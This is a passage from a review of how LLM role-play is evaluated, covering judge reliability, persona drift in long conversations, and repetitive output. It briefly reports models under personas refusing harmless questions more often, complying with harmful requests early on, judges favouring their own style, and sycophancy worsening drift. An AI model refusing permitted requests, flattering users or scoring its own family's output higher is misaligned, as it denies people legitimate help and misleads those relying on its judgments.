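Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly every item gets the same verdict. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), which is not about role-play, compares two model judges with human annotators on 130 items, of which the annotators approved 122. GPT-5 agreed with the annotators on 93.8% of the items but had a kappa of only 0.18, because it rejected only one of the eight items they had not approved. A judge that approved everything would also have reached 93.8% agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed only slightly more often, on 96.2% of the items, but it rejected six of the eight and had a kappa of 0.69.

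In role-play, *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports how well a single judge agreed with one of the paper's authors, who checked 50 items per task. Kappa was 0.96 for spotting refusals, 0.44 for how well a reply followed role-specific instructions, and 0.12 for how well it followed general instructions, where several replies were often equally good. A judge validated on one task can therefore be unreliable on another.

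For dialogue quality, scored on a five-point scale, the same paper reports agreement within one point 94% of the time but exact agreement only 64% of the time. Agreement within one point is easy to reach. Two people picking numbers from 1 to 5 at random would reach it 52% of the time, and a judge that always answered 4 would be within a point of every 3, 4 and 5.

Many studies report the correlation between human ratings and automatic scores, which is 1 when the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Correlation ignores constant differences. If a person rates three replies 2, 3 and 4 and an automatic judge rates them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1, even though the judge rates every reply one point higher. Correlation is therefore fine for ranking models but not for deciding whether a simulated patient is good enough for students.

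Agreement between human raters indicates how closely we can expect an automatic judge to match them. Among the influencer's three colleagues who passed the check, weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.36 to 0.51. If people who know the character agree no more than that, a judge that closely matched one of them would probably match the others less well.

### Word overlap and trained scorers

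The oldest automatic scores compare a reply with a reference, usually the next line from the real person or the original script. BLEU counts how many of the reply's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both contain in the same order. These methods suit tasks such as translation, where good answers tend to share words.

Good replies to the same message often share no words. If reply C is the reference, "Stay in your bunk. There's soup coming" would suit Tom but scores zero for word overlap. "Lie down. Drink the broth I bring you. And keep that doctor near you" shares 13 of its 14 words with reply C, even though it has Tom recommending a doctor.

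Peng and colleagues found almost no correlation between word overlap and human ratings of the influencer replies (−0.01 for BLEU and −0.04 for ROUGE-L). BERTScore, which uses a language model's representations of words to compare their meanings, had a higher correlation of 0.28. In one case, a follower thanks the influencer, who answers, "Because we're friends!" The model wrote the equivalent of "No problem." People rated the model's reply 3.83 out of 5, but its BLEU score was 0.

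Another approach is to train a scorer on human ratings to predict how people would rate a new reply, as was done for the CHARACTERBENCH judge. Such a scorer, often called a reward model, needs no reference and gives the same reply the same score every time. But it learns its raters' priorities, so one trained on the overall ratings from the negotiation study would learn mainly to reward interesting replies. A scorer trained on replies from the clumsy models of 2023 may also miss the subtler faults of a 2026 model.

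### Model judges

Most recent role-play tests use a general-purpose model as the judge, with written instructions and no special training. Some newer judges agree with people about as closely as people agree with one another. *RoleFUZZER* (2026) tests whether models keep to the rules of an assigned role. As the judge, GPT-5 mini agreed with human annotators on 76.1% of ratings, and the annotators agreed with each other on 77.0%. For clear rule breaches, the figures were 90.7% and 91.0%. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), GPT-5.1's scores on 200 role-play queries correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two annotators, whose scores correlated at 0.88 with each other.

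*EvolvingWorld* (2026) reports even closer agreement for paired comparisons, with its judge matching the majority of three annotators 90% to 100% of the time on questions about the characters. But one of the comparisons set Gemini 3.1 Pro against the much older GPT-4o, and people and the judge strongly favoured the same models. If each preferred the same model 95% of the time, they would agree on about 90% of the pairs by chance.

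Lu and colleagues split their results by who wrote the reply, which shows how an average can mislead. Of the four judges they tried on the negotiation, Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the human ratings. They then gave it six rated replies from the conversation as examples. The table shows its correlations with those ratings.

| | Scripted replies | Model's replies | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|
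| Overall quality, no examples | 0.632 | −0.001 | 0.519 |
| Overall quality, six examples | 0.516 | 0.659 | 0.659 |
| Naturalness, no examples | 0.178 | 0.096 | 0.157 |
| Naturalness, six examples | 0.424 | 0.062 | 0.406 |

Without examples, the judge could tell better scripted lines from worse ones but could not tell which of the model's lines people liked. Examples fixed this for overall quality but not for naturalness, where the correlation with human ratings of the model's lines was still only 0.062. This is a problem for anyone tuning a model to sound more human, because they need a judge that can rank the model's own replies. The examples also came from the conversation the judge was scoring, so its agreement with people may be lower in new scenarios.

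The judge did better at choosing between two replies. It compared each pair 50 times, in random order, and the share of its votes for the model's reply correlated at 0.656 with the share of people who preferred that reply. In three further scenarios, which had no human ratings to check it against, the judge consistently preferred the scripted replies. These scenarios gave weaker evidence that the gap in ratings widens, as the trend fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067).

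### Naming the speaker

*PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests model judges on the more basic task of recognising who is talking. Each item is a two-line exchange. The judge is told who speaks the first line and has to pick the speaker of the second from four candidates, using a profile of each. Most of the 28,565 items come from English novels, 1,658 from Chinese screenplays, and 699 from videos in which an expert explains a subject to people at five levels of knowledge. For the novels and screenplays, the wrong candidates are the characters whose profiles most resemble the correct speaker's.

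The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the right speaker 68.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 40.9% and GPT-3.5 scored 33.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Twenty students scored 90.8%. Reasoning models did better than others. QwQ-32B scored 54.0%, compared with 37.7% for Qwen2.5-32B, which is the same size but has no reasoning training. Two models with extra role-play training did worse than the versions without it.

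The 68.8% and 90.8% scores aren't directly comparable, because the students answered only 50 items, all of which DeepSeek-R1 had confidently got wrong. Zhou and colleagues consider this choice conservative because the items are hard. But items that are hard for DeepSeek-R1 aren't necessarily hard for people, and they don't report Gemini's score on the same 50.

The whole benchmark also consists of items that were hard for a strong model. The researchers started with more than 110,000 exchanges and removed very short lines and every item for which Qwen-max gave the right answer a probability above 50%. Qwen-max scored only 36.1% on the remaining items. If the probability filter accounts for nearly all the removals, Qwen-max would have answered roughly 80% of the original pool correctly. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may bias the results, especially against Qwen models.

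Some items are also faulty. One lists both "Huck Finn" and "Huckleberry Finn" as candidates. Another, from *A Storm of Swords*, marks Tywin Lannister as the correct speaker, but according to the paper's own explanation, the speaker must be Tyrion.

A judge in a role-play test already knows which character the model is playing, so it can assess a reply that doesn't reveal who is speaking. The researchers' main argument, that a judge who can't tell who is speaking can't assess how well a model plays a character, is therefore too strong. For example, if Tom is one of four sailors and is described as curt, he might answer "Six" when someone asks when supper is. A judge who has read the description can see that the answer fits Tom, even though any of the four could have said it. The judge can also see that a bulleted list wouldn't suit any of them.

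Recognising the speaker does matter when a reply sounds like a similar character instead of the intended one. In one item, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 75% chance that Hermione Granger had spoken one of Ron Weasley's lines, because of the line's measured tone. It would probably also have accepted the line as a good performance of Hermione. A judge with this weakness can reject a generic reply but can't confirm that a reply belongs to one particular character.

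Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether judges that are better at recognising speakers also agree better with human ratings. A comparison with *PersonaArena* suggests that the two may be only weakly related. DeepSeek-R1 came second in naming speakers, at 64.8%, but a judge listed under that name in *PersonaArena* had the lowest correlation with human ratings, at 0.330, against 0.669 for Qwen3-32B. This is weak evidence, because that judge may have been a much smaller version of DeepSeek-R1.

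The newest models in PersonaEval date from mid-2025. Two versions of DeepSeek-V3 released three months apart scored 38.2% and 43.4%, so current models probably score well above 68.8%. This is consistent with other studies in which GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini agreed closely with human annotators, though those studies set easier tasks.

### Judges that like their own style

Lu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models favour text they generated themselves. In role-play, a judge with this bias may also favour generic replies. It would then score reply A higher for the same style that makes it a poor portrayal of Tom.

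Researchers have mostly guarded against this bias instead of measuring it in role-play. *GroupToM-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand groups of people, reports a correlation of 0.76 between GPT-5 and expert scorers but notes that a slight preference for the judge's own style may remain. One safeguard is to have judges from other companies score the same replies. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, used GPT-5.5 to score 16 models. The highest marks for general reply quality went to GPT-5.4 (4.73 out of 5) and GPT-5.1 (4.67), both from the judge's family, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (4.57). When Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro rescored some of the replies, large differences between models remained, but small differences among the top models changed with the judge, so the GPT models' narrow lead is weak evidence that their replies are better.

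Adding a second judge doesn't reveal a bias that both judges share. In *From Facts to Insights*, the scores of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro differed by less than 0.04 on every dimension. If both gave higher scores to polite, well-organised prose, they would also agree about reply A. Panels of judges have the same weakness. The scores from PersonaArena's panel of three models, with a fourth to settle disputes, correlated with human ratings at 0.683, barely above the 0.669 of its best member. That member did better than the panel on four of the eight scales.

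A more direct test would be to have a model rewrite replies that people consider in character, using an assistant's style but keeping the content the same. If people rated the rewrites lower than the originals and the judge didn't, the judge would be rewarding generic replies. None of the studies in this section ran such a test.

The order of the replies can also affect a judge's choice. In one comparison by Peng and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the better of two replies by a fictional character, then chose again with the order reversed. Its choice changed in 32% of cases on one task and 39% on another. Many of those pairs were probably close, but a study that showed each pair only once would have recorded a winner for each.

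### Giving the judge something to compare with

A judge that has never heard of a character has to rely on the description and its own assumptions. Peng and colleagues therefore gave their judge, GPT-4.1, the influencer's real reply to each comment and some reference material about how the influencer usually behaves. The judge listed the flaws in the model's reply and gave each a severity from 1 to 5. The score is

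$$S = \max\left(0,\ 100 - 5\sum_f v_f\right)$$

where *v* is the severity of flaw *f*. A reply with one flaw of severity 4 and another of severity 2 scores 70.

The form of the reference material made a large difference.

| Reference material | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Raw comments and replies | 0.355 |
| Summaries from the data the role-playing model also used | 0.448 |
| Summaries from separate data | 0.561 |

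The summaries describe facts about the influencer, habits of speech, and typical reactions to situations such as praise or hostility. Peng and colleagues suggest that the middle version did worse because it rewards a model for matching material it has already seen. Every version included some reference material, so the results show that its form matters but don't show how much a judge gains from having any. Even the best judge's scores agreed with human ratings much more on speaking style (0.576) than on whether the influencer would react that way (0.289). All the human ratings concern 90 replies written for one influencer.

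*RAVEL* (2026) tests judges with and without a reference text, but on writing tasks rather than role-play. Of the parts it removed from the judge's instructions, a good reference text mattered most, improving agreement with 36 expert annotators by 36% on one task.

A few sample exchanges would help a judge assess Tom more than a longer list of adjectives, because they would show how curt he is and what he does when someone mentions a doctor. The judge would still need to be told that other answers can be right, or it may penalise a reply for differing from the samples, as word-overlap metrics do.

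### Individual tastes

People may also disagree because they want different things. One user enjoys a slow conversation in which Tom gradually comes to trust a stranger, and another wants a mutiny by the third message. Zhu and colleagues built PALATE, a benchmark that scores role-play against the tastes of individual users. Five volunteers chatted with characters and rated their satisfaction with each reply, producing 5,133 ratings. A model used part of each person's history to write a rubric listing what that user tends to reward and dislike.

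To test the rubrics, the researchers took pairs of replies from the same conversation that the user had rated differently, and checked whether the judge ranked them in the same order as the user. Random guessing would be right half the time. They used pairs because most ratings were high, so a judge that gave every reply a typical score would have looked accurate.

| Rubric | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 | User 5 | Average |
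|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 0.540 | 0.544 | 0.712 | 0.743 | 0.526 | 0.613 |
| General | 0.455 | 0.556 | 0.479 | 0.621 | 0.427 | 0.507 |

In both rows the judge also saw the user's next message. Without that message, the averages were 0.551 and 0.480. The general rubric covers the usual qualities of good role-play, but on average it predicted these users' satisfaction no better than chance. The personal rubrics did better mostly because of two users, and for the other three they were only slightly better than chance.

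A model's score depends on the earlier conversation it is given, so Zhu and colleagues also trained a simulator on each user's messages and let it talk freely with the 16 models. When they improved a character's earlier lines, the models' next replies scored about 0.21 points higher on a five-point scale, and when they made those lines worse, the replies scored about 0.13 points lower.

No model came first for all five simulated users. Qwen3-Max had the highest score for user 1 but ranked 13th of 16 for user 4. The judge's agreement with the real user 1 was only 0.540, so Qwen3-Max's first place for that user is unreliable. Confirming the rankings would require the five real users to rate all 16 models themselves, which they haven't done.

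### Choosing a measure

A model judge is most reliable on narrow questions with a definite answer, such as whether a character has contradicted himself or broken a rule of his role. Researchers can check the judge against a few hundred replies labelled by people, provided the sample contains enough failures to make kappa informative. A medical school that uses simulated patients should separately check how many failures the judge catches, because a judge that approves nearly everything can agree with human raters on most replies and still miss the one in which a patient denies an allergy specified in its role.

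To judge whether a reply fits the character, a model needs sample lines as well as a description, and the people who check its ratings should know the character. Its scores can show that one version of a prompt is much better than another, but a difference of a tenth of a point is too small to rely on, especially if the judge and one of the models being compared come from the same company.

Measuring naturalness still requires human raters, who ideally compare each reply with something a real person said. Where suitable human conversations exist, a measure such as Eval4Sim can track progress between rounds of human testing. An automatic judge's rating of how human a reply sounds is a poor substitute for human ratings until someone has checked it on model-written replies separately from human-written ones.

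Comparing a model's replies with those it writes for other characters, or for no character, is a safer test of whether they are generic than asking a judge that may also favor generic replies. A particular person's own ratings are the best available measure of whether that person will enjoy talking to Tom.

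## How characters fade over long conversations

Persona drift shows up as a change in a fidelity score with turn number. If $s_t$ is the score at turn *t*, the drift by that turn is

$$D_t = s_t - s_1$$

The comparison is fair only if the questions at both turns reveal the character equally well. A relative score can also mislead, as in the negotiation study, where the model's ratings fell mainly relative to the script's.

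A falling score doesn't show what the character is turning into, and finding out takes several comparisons. Suppose Tom has exchanged sixty messages with a cabin boy who jokes constantly, and the boy then burns his hand. Tom may answer with numbered first-aid steps, which is a return to default behaviour. He may be pious in one run of the conversation and jolly in the next, which is random wandering. Or he may start joking like the boy, which is convergence with the other speaker.

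| Pattern | Distance from Tom's first answers | Distance from the model without a persona | Distance from the other speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to default | Grows | Shrinks | No steady change |
| Random wandering | Grows | No steady change | No steady change |
| Convergence | Grows | No steady change | Shrinks |

*SPASM* (2026) uses only the first of these distances. The researchers ask the character about its concerns, emotions and motivation before a conversation starts, then repeat the questions at later turns. They convert each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and measure how far the later vectors are from the first. This takes little compute and needs no judge, but the distance grows in all three cases, so it can't distinguish them. Also, if the other speaker is an assistant model with no persona, converging with it looks the same as returning to default.

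### A hundred rounds with eight characters

*Persistent Personas?* compares the characters that models play with both their intended personality and the model's default. The researchers tested seven instruction-tuned models: two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played eight fictional characters, including the conceited hunter Gaston, the vampire Lestat and the murderous computer HAL 9000, and also had the same kinds of conversation with no persona.

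Each conversation lasted 102 rounds, each with a user message and a reply. In half of the conversations, the user interviewed the character with questions written by GPT-4o, such as where the character grew up. In the other half, the user asked for everyday help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon. Those requests came from PRISM, a collection of real conversations with language models. The researchers ran each list of messages in two random orders, for a total of 36 conversations per model.

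Generating a new hundred-round conversation for every test question would have taken too many resources, so the researchers generated each conversation once and cut it at ten evenly spaced points (0, 11, 22 and so on, up to the full 102 rounds). They placed each opening portion, or prefix, before the same fixed test questions. A model therefore answers each question as if it had come up at the start, after 11 rounds, after 22 rounds, and so on. Because the question stays the same and the model always picks its most probable token, any change in the answer comes from the conversation before it.

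Scores for knowledge, style and staying in character fell as the conversations went on, and fell faster in the task conversations. Answers to questions about the character's own life and expertise also got worse, though here the two kinds of conversation did not differ significantly. In personality interviews, the characters' Big Five scores moved away from the reference profiles and toward those of the model without a persona, particularly after task conversations.

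The researchers also compared the wording of the replies, using a program that finds patterns (words or combinations of words) that distinguish one set of texts from another. For Gaston as played by Gemini, these included "Magnificent", and for Gemini without a persona they included the combination "As", "an" and "AI". Over the conversations, the characters' patterns became rarer in their replies, while those of the model without a persona became more common. After the full conversations, the program found 41.27% fewer distinguishing patterns than at the start (95% confidence interval 36.50% to 45.73%).

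### Default behaviour or disorder

The personality scores alone would not distinguish a model returning to its default personality from one answering erratically. Suppose a character should score 1 out of 5 for agreeableness and the model without a persona scores 4.5. Random answers would average 3, which would also move the score toward the default.

The word patterns are much harder to explain that way. A model that played Gaston erratically would stop saying "Magnificent", but we wouldn't expect it to start saying "As an AI", and its replies would still be easy to tell from the default ones. The replies to harmful requests also suggest a drift toward the default. At first, models playing characters complied with such requests more often than models without a persona, but their refusal rates approached the default as the conversation went on. After 102 rounds of interview, Gemma 3 27B,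 playing Lestat, answered a question about crack cocaine with "I am programmed to be a safe and helpful AI assistant".

Refusals of harmless questions fit this pattern less well. Models with personas refused more of these questions from the beginning, and the rate rose further in the interviews. But some refusals were in character. Gemini, playing the sarcastic teenager Juno MacGuff, declined to give Minnie Mouse's home address because Juno was not "some Disney character's personal assistant". Counting refusals therefore doesn't show whether a model refused in character or as an assistant.

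The conversations were synthetic, which limits how far the results apply to real use. The user's messages came from a fixed list and did not depend on the replies, so nobody followed up on an answer or objected when the model broke character. The task conversations also jumped between unrelated subjects, which may make a character harder to maintain than in a long conversation about one task. At 102 rounds, they were longer than 99.99% of the chats in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations, although their shorter prefixes are of ordinary length.

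Only one author checked the judge, and the two gave exactly the same personality score 62% of the time. The judge would exaggerate the drift if it scored a calmer tone as a lost character. If it were always too harsh, that would not create a decline, because the study compares early and late answers to the same questions, and the word counts don't depend on the judge. All eight characters also appeared in the models' training data. Tom exists only in his five-sentence description, so he might fade faster.

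### Does the description lose attention?

The best-known explanation for drift involves attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. For each new token, each of the model's attention heads distributes a total weight of 1 over all the tokens so far. Tom's description stays in the text, but it shares that weight with more tokens as the conversation grows. If the weight were spread evenly, his roughly 30-token description would get 10% of it in a 300-token conversation and 0.1% in a 30,000-token one.

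Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, proposed this explanation after having two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own instruction, such as to always reply in French or to be very happy. At each round, the researchers replaced the partner's message with a test question and had a program score the answer, for example by estimating the probability that it was in French. Averaged over 200 conversations, the models followed their own instructions less and less. They also began to follow their partner's instruction, which they could only pick up from its messages. A test that scored only the original instruction would have missed this convergence.

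The researchers then measured attention in a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B. In the attention head they plotted, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed nearly constant while the model wrote a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If the growing conversation had diluted attention evenly, the share would have declined smoothly, so Li and colleagues suggested that the drops are caused by the other speaker's text, which differs more from the prompt than the model's own text does. They acknowledged that they had shown only that attention decay and drift occur together.

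To test whether one causes the other, they raised the prompt's share of attention, $\pi$, to

$$\pi' = \pi^k, \qquad 0 \le k \le 1$$

With *k* = 0.5, for example, a share of 4% becomes 20%. This made the models follow their instructions better but reduced their accuracy somewhat on a general knowledge test. But extra attention to an instruction might strengthen its effect at any point in a conversation, even if a loss of attention had not weakened it.

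The case for dilution would be stronger if restoring attention to the character description helped most where its share of attention had fallen furthest. Dilution also predicts that conversations of equal length cause equal drift, whatever they are about. If a character fades while its description's share of attention holds steady, or fades faster with one subject than another at the same length, something else must contribute.

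A 2026 study supports part of the explanation. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, gave a model two different prompts followed by exactly the same text and measured how much the model's internal activity differed between the two runs. After *t* tokens of shared text, the difference shrank roughly as

$$\delta(t) \propto t^{-\alpha}$$

with an exponent of about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models, beyond the first few layers. At 0.6, making the text ten times as long leaves about a quarter of the difference. When Xiang increased attention to the prompt enough to cancel the dilution, the decay stopped or reversed, so dilution does weaken a prompt's direct influence.

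Xiang's other results are evidence against falling attention as the main problem. Attention weight was a poor measure of influence, because some tokens attract a lot of weight but carry no information about the prompt. In conversations with several turns, a boost that grew with length tended to improve instruction-following, but no more than a constant boost of the same average size. If falling attention were the main problem, the growing boost should have worked better. Xiang also held the later text fixed to isolate the prompt's effect. In a real conversation, Tom's curt replies stay in the context and could keep him curt after the description has lost much of its influence.

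How quickly a character fades depends on what a conversation contains as well as how long it is. *Persistent Personas?* found that characters still faded faster in the task conversations when it compared conversations with the same number of tokens. All the conversations also fit within the models' context windows, since the longest for each model was between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens and every model could read at least 131,000.

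Models also don't necessarily forget what they were told. *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o could repeat earlier instructions word for word in 61% of cases, and almost word for word in most others, yet often failed to follow them. When a new request conflicted with an earlier instruction to keep something private, the model's attention went mainly to the new request. This suggests competition between instructions rather than forgetting, although attention maps are weak evidence for the reason Xiang gives.

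The shape of the decline is less informative about its cause. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off in rewriting tasks and with simulated customers, and that reminders changed the level at which it settled. But a power-law decline also flattens with time, so this result is compatible with dilution. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) still lists attention decay as a contributing cause and adds that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, may make drift worse.

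### Whether larger models drift more

Two studies appear to disagree about how model size affects drift. *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (2024) found that larger models drifted more. Choi, Hong and colleagues had two copies of a model discuss 36 personal themes, borrowed from a psychology experiment on how strangers become close. After 12, 24 and 36 themes, the model filled in 14 questionnaires on personality, relationships, motivation and emotion. They counted a trait as stable if its score did not change significantly. The table gives the number of stable traits out of 40.

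| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 23 (8B) | 6 (70B) | 7 (405B) |
| Mixtral | 27 (8x7B) | 19 (8x22B) | – |
| Qwen2 | 20 (7B) | 16 (72B) | – |

The smallest model in each family was the most stable. The models in this comparison had no character to play, so this stability does not show that small models are better at staying in character. The small models often declined to discuss their lives because they were AI systems, or explained the theme in general terms. The large models invented memories, regrets and relationships, and Choi and colleagues suggest that these inventions then shaped their later answers.

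The test also favours erratic models, because noisy answers make a real change harder to detect. A statistically insignificant difference between two questionnaires doesn't show that the trait stayed the same.

*Persistent Personas?* found the opposite, that larger models lost less of their assigned character, though even the largest lost some. The studies' designs differ in almost every respect.

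| | Choi and colleagues | *Persistent Personas?* |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned character | None in the size comparison | Eight fictional characters |
| Other speaker | A copy of the same model | A fixed list of user messages |
| Length | 36 themes | 102 rounds |
| Model sizes | 7B to 405B | 4B to 49B, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| What counts as drift | Any significant change in the model's questionnaire answers | A worse fit with the character |

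Both findings can be true, because a large model may be more willing to make up a self when it has none and also better at keeping to one someone has described. For anyone who wants a model to play Tom, *Persistent Personas?* is the more relevant study.

In a second experiment, Choi and colleagues assigned personas to the two models they considered worst affected. Llama 3.1 405B went from 7 stable traits to 10 with emotionally sensitive personas and 16 with outgoing, goal-oriented ones. GPT-4o went from 5 to 6 with the emotionally sensitive personas, but fell to 2 with the outgoing ones. A persona description can therefore make a large model's traits more stable, but not reliably.

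### Assistants that stop sounding like assistants

A model's default behaviour can itself change during a conversation. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied movement away from the assistant character in programming sessions where a model edits files and runs tools for hours. Volunteers donated 57 real sessions. The researchers copied a session at a chosen point, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, and discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the rest of the session. For comparison, they asked the same model the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length.

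A typical question was which programming language the model liked best. A model might say it had no preferences after filler but choose Python after a real session. A judge scored how assistant-like each answer was, from 0 to 3. The models were tested at up to 12 points in one session of 9,643 steps, and 17 of the 23 scored at least 0.30 lower than after filler. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest drop among the fully tested models, at 0.83, while Command R7B became slightly more assistant-like. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 dropped by 1.20 and GPT-6 hardly changed.

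Across the full set of sessions, this drift had already appeared at the first point measured, a tenth of the way in, and declined slightly after that. Condensing the conversation to save space, which happened 169 times, made almost no difference. The comparison with filler also shows that length alone did not cause the drift, which is further evidence against simple dilution. An excerpt from an unrelated session or a shuffled excerpt had a similar effect to the real one, so the cause seems to be the general character of programming work rather than anything in a particular session.

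The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. The main judge's scores fell by an average of 0.165 over all 57 sessions, but scores from other companies' judges disagreed even about the direction of the change. The scores did agree on which models drifted more, and simple counts of hedging phrases and expressions of preference showed the same shift without any judge. All 23 models read a session written by a Claude model, so some of the drift may be convergence with another writer's style. *The Assistant Axis* found only slight drift in coding conversations of up to 15 turns, and much more in conversations about therapy or philosophy.

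For role-play, these results mean that a model's first reply without a persona is a poor baseline for its hundredth reply in character. The baseline should come from running the model without a persona through a conversation of the same length and kind, as *Persistent Personas?* did.

### A persona that no longer says "I"

A model can also lose its character in a single turn. In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, received an ordinary greeting from its user and replied as if Paul were someone else. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, first suspected that the persona had gradually weakened as the agent answered automatic "heartbeat" messages, which prompt it at intervals to check for work. Replaying the incident with the persona in the system prompt produced no failures in 46 attempts.

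The actual cause was a software fault. The program supplied Paul's description when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed, while keeping the earlier conversation. Fraile Navarro reproduced both conditions. None of 20 sessions failed when the description was present at every turn, but 37 of 40 failed without it. Failures were as common after one heartbeat message as after fifteen (10 of 10 sessions in each case).

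The persona sometimes survived without the description. When a friendly exchange with a person came before the test instead of a heartbeat message, the model stayed in character as Paul in all 20 sessions. The conversation could sustain the character for a while, as one would expect if earlier replies serve as examples, but one impersonal automatic message was enough to end it. Putting the description back restored Paul in 10 of 10 sessions.

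Some of the failures did not show in ordinary conversation. When the user objected, 13 of the 37 affected agents went back to chatting normally. Fraile Navarro then ran a larger test in which agents that seemed to have recovered had to say who was speaking. Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, while all 17 agents that had kept the description throughout did so. The rest said they were Claude, sometimes adding that Paul was the bot's name. Fraile Navarro devised this way of classifying the answers after coders disagreed about the original method, which had given similar results (0 of 18 and 15 of 17).

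These results come from one persona and one model, and the cause was a missing persona description, not one given much earlier in the conversation. They still expose a weakness in fidelity tests, because a judge who reads Tom's replies for tone and facts could pass a model that knows about Tom but no longer speaks as him. Asking directly who is speaking catches this, as does checking whether the character refers to himself by name.

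### When both speakers are models

Researchers often test long role-play by having a second model play the user, which brings in the second model's habits too. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies moved toward a region of style and content typical of that model, which they call an attractor, whatever the topic. Repeated runs ended in similar regions, and so did runs where neither copy had a side to defend.

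How separate the regions are is less certain. Ko and Geiping divide the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies, and treat any result above 1 as separation. That score equals

$$S = \frac{D^2 + W_A + W_B}{W_A}$$

where *D* is the distance between the centres of the two regions and the *W*'s are their spreads. It is above 1 even when *D* is zero, and two identical regions would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2. The plotted paths and the repeated runs are better evidence that the end states differ.

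When two different models debated, each moved toward the other's usual end state, but not equally. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly influenced its partners, which picked up habits such as commenting on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. The models were arguing positions rather than playing characters, so the study doesn't show that Tom would change in the same way.

Anthropic reported the best-known end state of this kind in 2025. When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, over 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols, according to Ko and Geiping's summary. This pattern is neither random nor much like the model's ordinary first reply. If a simulated medical student and a simulated Tom end by thanking each other at length, the cause may be either model or the pairing. Running the same Tom against a fixed list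 of questions would help identify the cause.

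## Why preference training makes replies alike

A character can be generic from the start of a conversation. A model asked in a hundred new conversations to invent a name for Tom's cabin boy will probably keep returning to a few names. Different models may also give much the same replies as one another. Researchers use the term mode collapse, after the statistical mode (the most common value), when a model's output concentrates on a few typical replies even though many would be acceptable. Many of them blame preference training, but experiments on separate training stages suggest that it is only one of several causes.

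### Counting different replies

The simplest measure is the collision probability, the chance that two replies drawn at random are the same. If reply *i* has probability $p_i$, then

$$C = \sum_i p_i^2$$

If a model names the cabin boy Will half the time, Jack 30% of the time and Ned 20% of the time, *C* is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Its inverse, 1/*C*, is the effective number of choices, which here is 2.6. Ten equally likely names would give 10.

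This works for names and survey answers, but whole replies rarely match word for word. "Lie down and have some broth" and "Get some broth in you and lie down" are different sentences with the same meaning. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts distinct meanings. A program goes through a model's answers in order and keeps each one only if a classifier finds that it differs in meaning from every answer kept so far. The classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of one test set and 88% of another, so the counts are approximate.

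The Vendi score allows for degrees of similarity. It starts from a table *K* of the similarity between every pair of *n* replies, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of *K*/*n*, which reflect how the replies group together, then give

$$V = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

The score runs from 1, when all replies are identical, to *n*, when they are all unrelated. If two of three replies are identical and the third is unrelated, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the score is 1.9.

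Neither the collision probability nor the Vendi score measures the quality of replies. Gibberish would therefore appear highly varied, and replies would appear more uniform if a model stopped making mistakes.

### The same names in story after story

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) reported in *Artificial Hivemind* that models repeat themselves and resemble one another when answering requests from Infinity-Chat, a large collection of open-ended requests. In the paper's best-known example, the models' metaphors about time fell into two clusters.

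Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined that example and found that several kinds of analysis, including labels for what each answer compares time to, contradict the two clusters. They also objected to using the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts as the baseline. Any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a soup recipe, however original the writers are. They report that some of the effect remains but that much of it comes from answering the same prompt, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

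Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German, each including five given pictures or words. When the models chose names freely, two characters drawn at random from one model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average. A model's most common name typically accounted for over a fifth of its characters.

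Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most frequent names in all four languages. Their popularity among real people doesn't explain this. Leo is also the top name in the French birth records the researchers used, but it accounts for 0.7% of births and 16.6% of the characters in the French stories. The models did differ, though. Gemma 3 27B, for example, often used the name Tiber in English, while the others did not.

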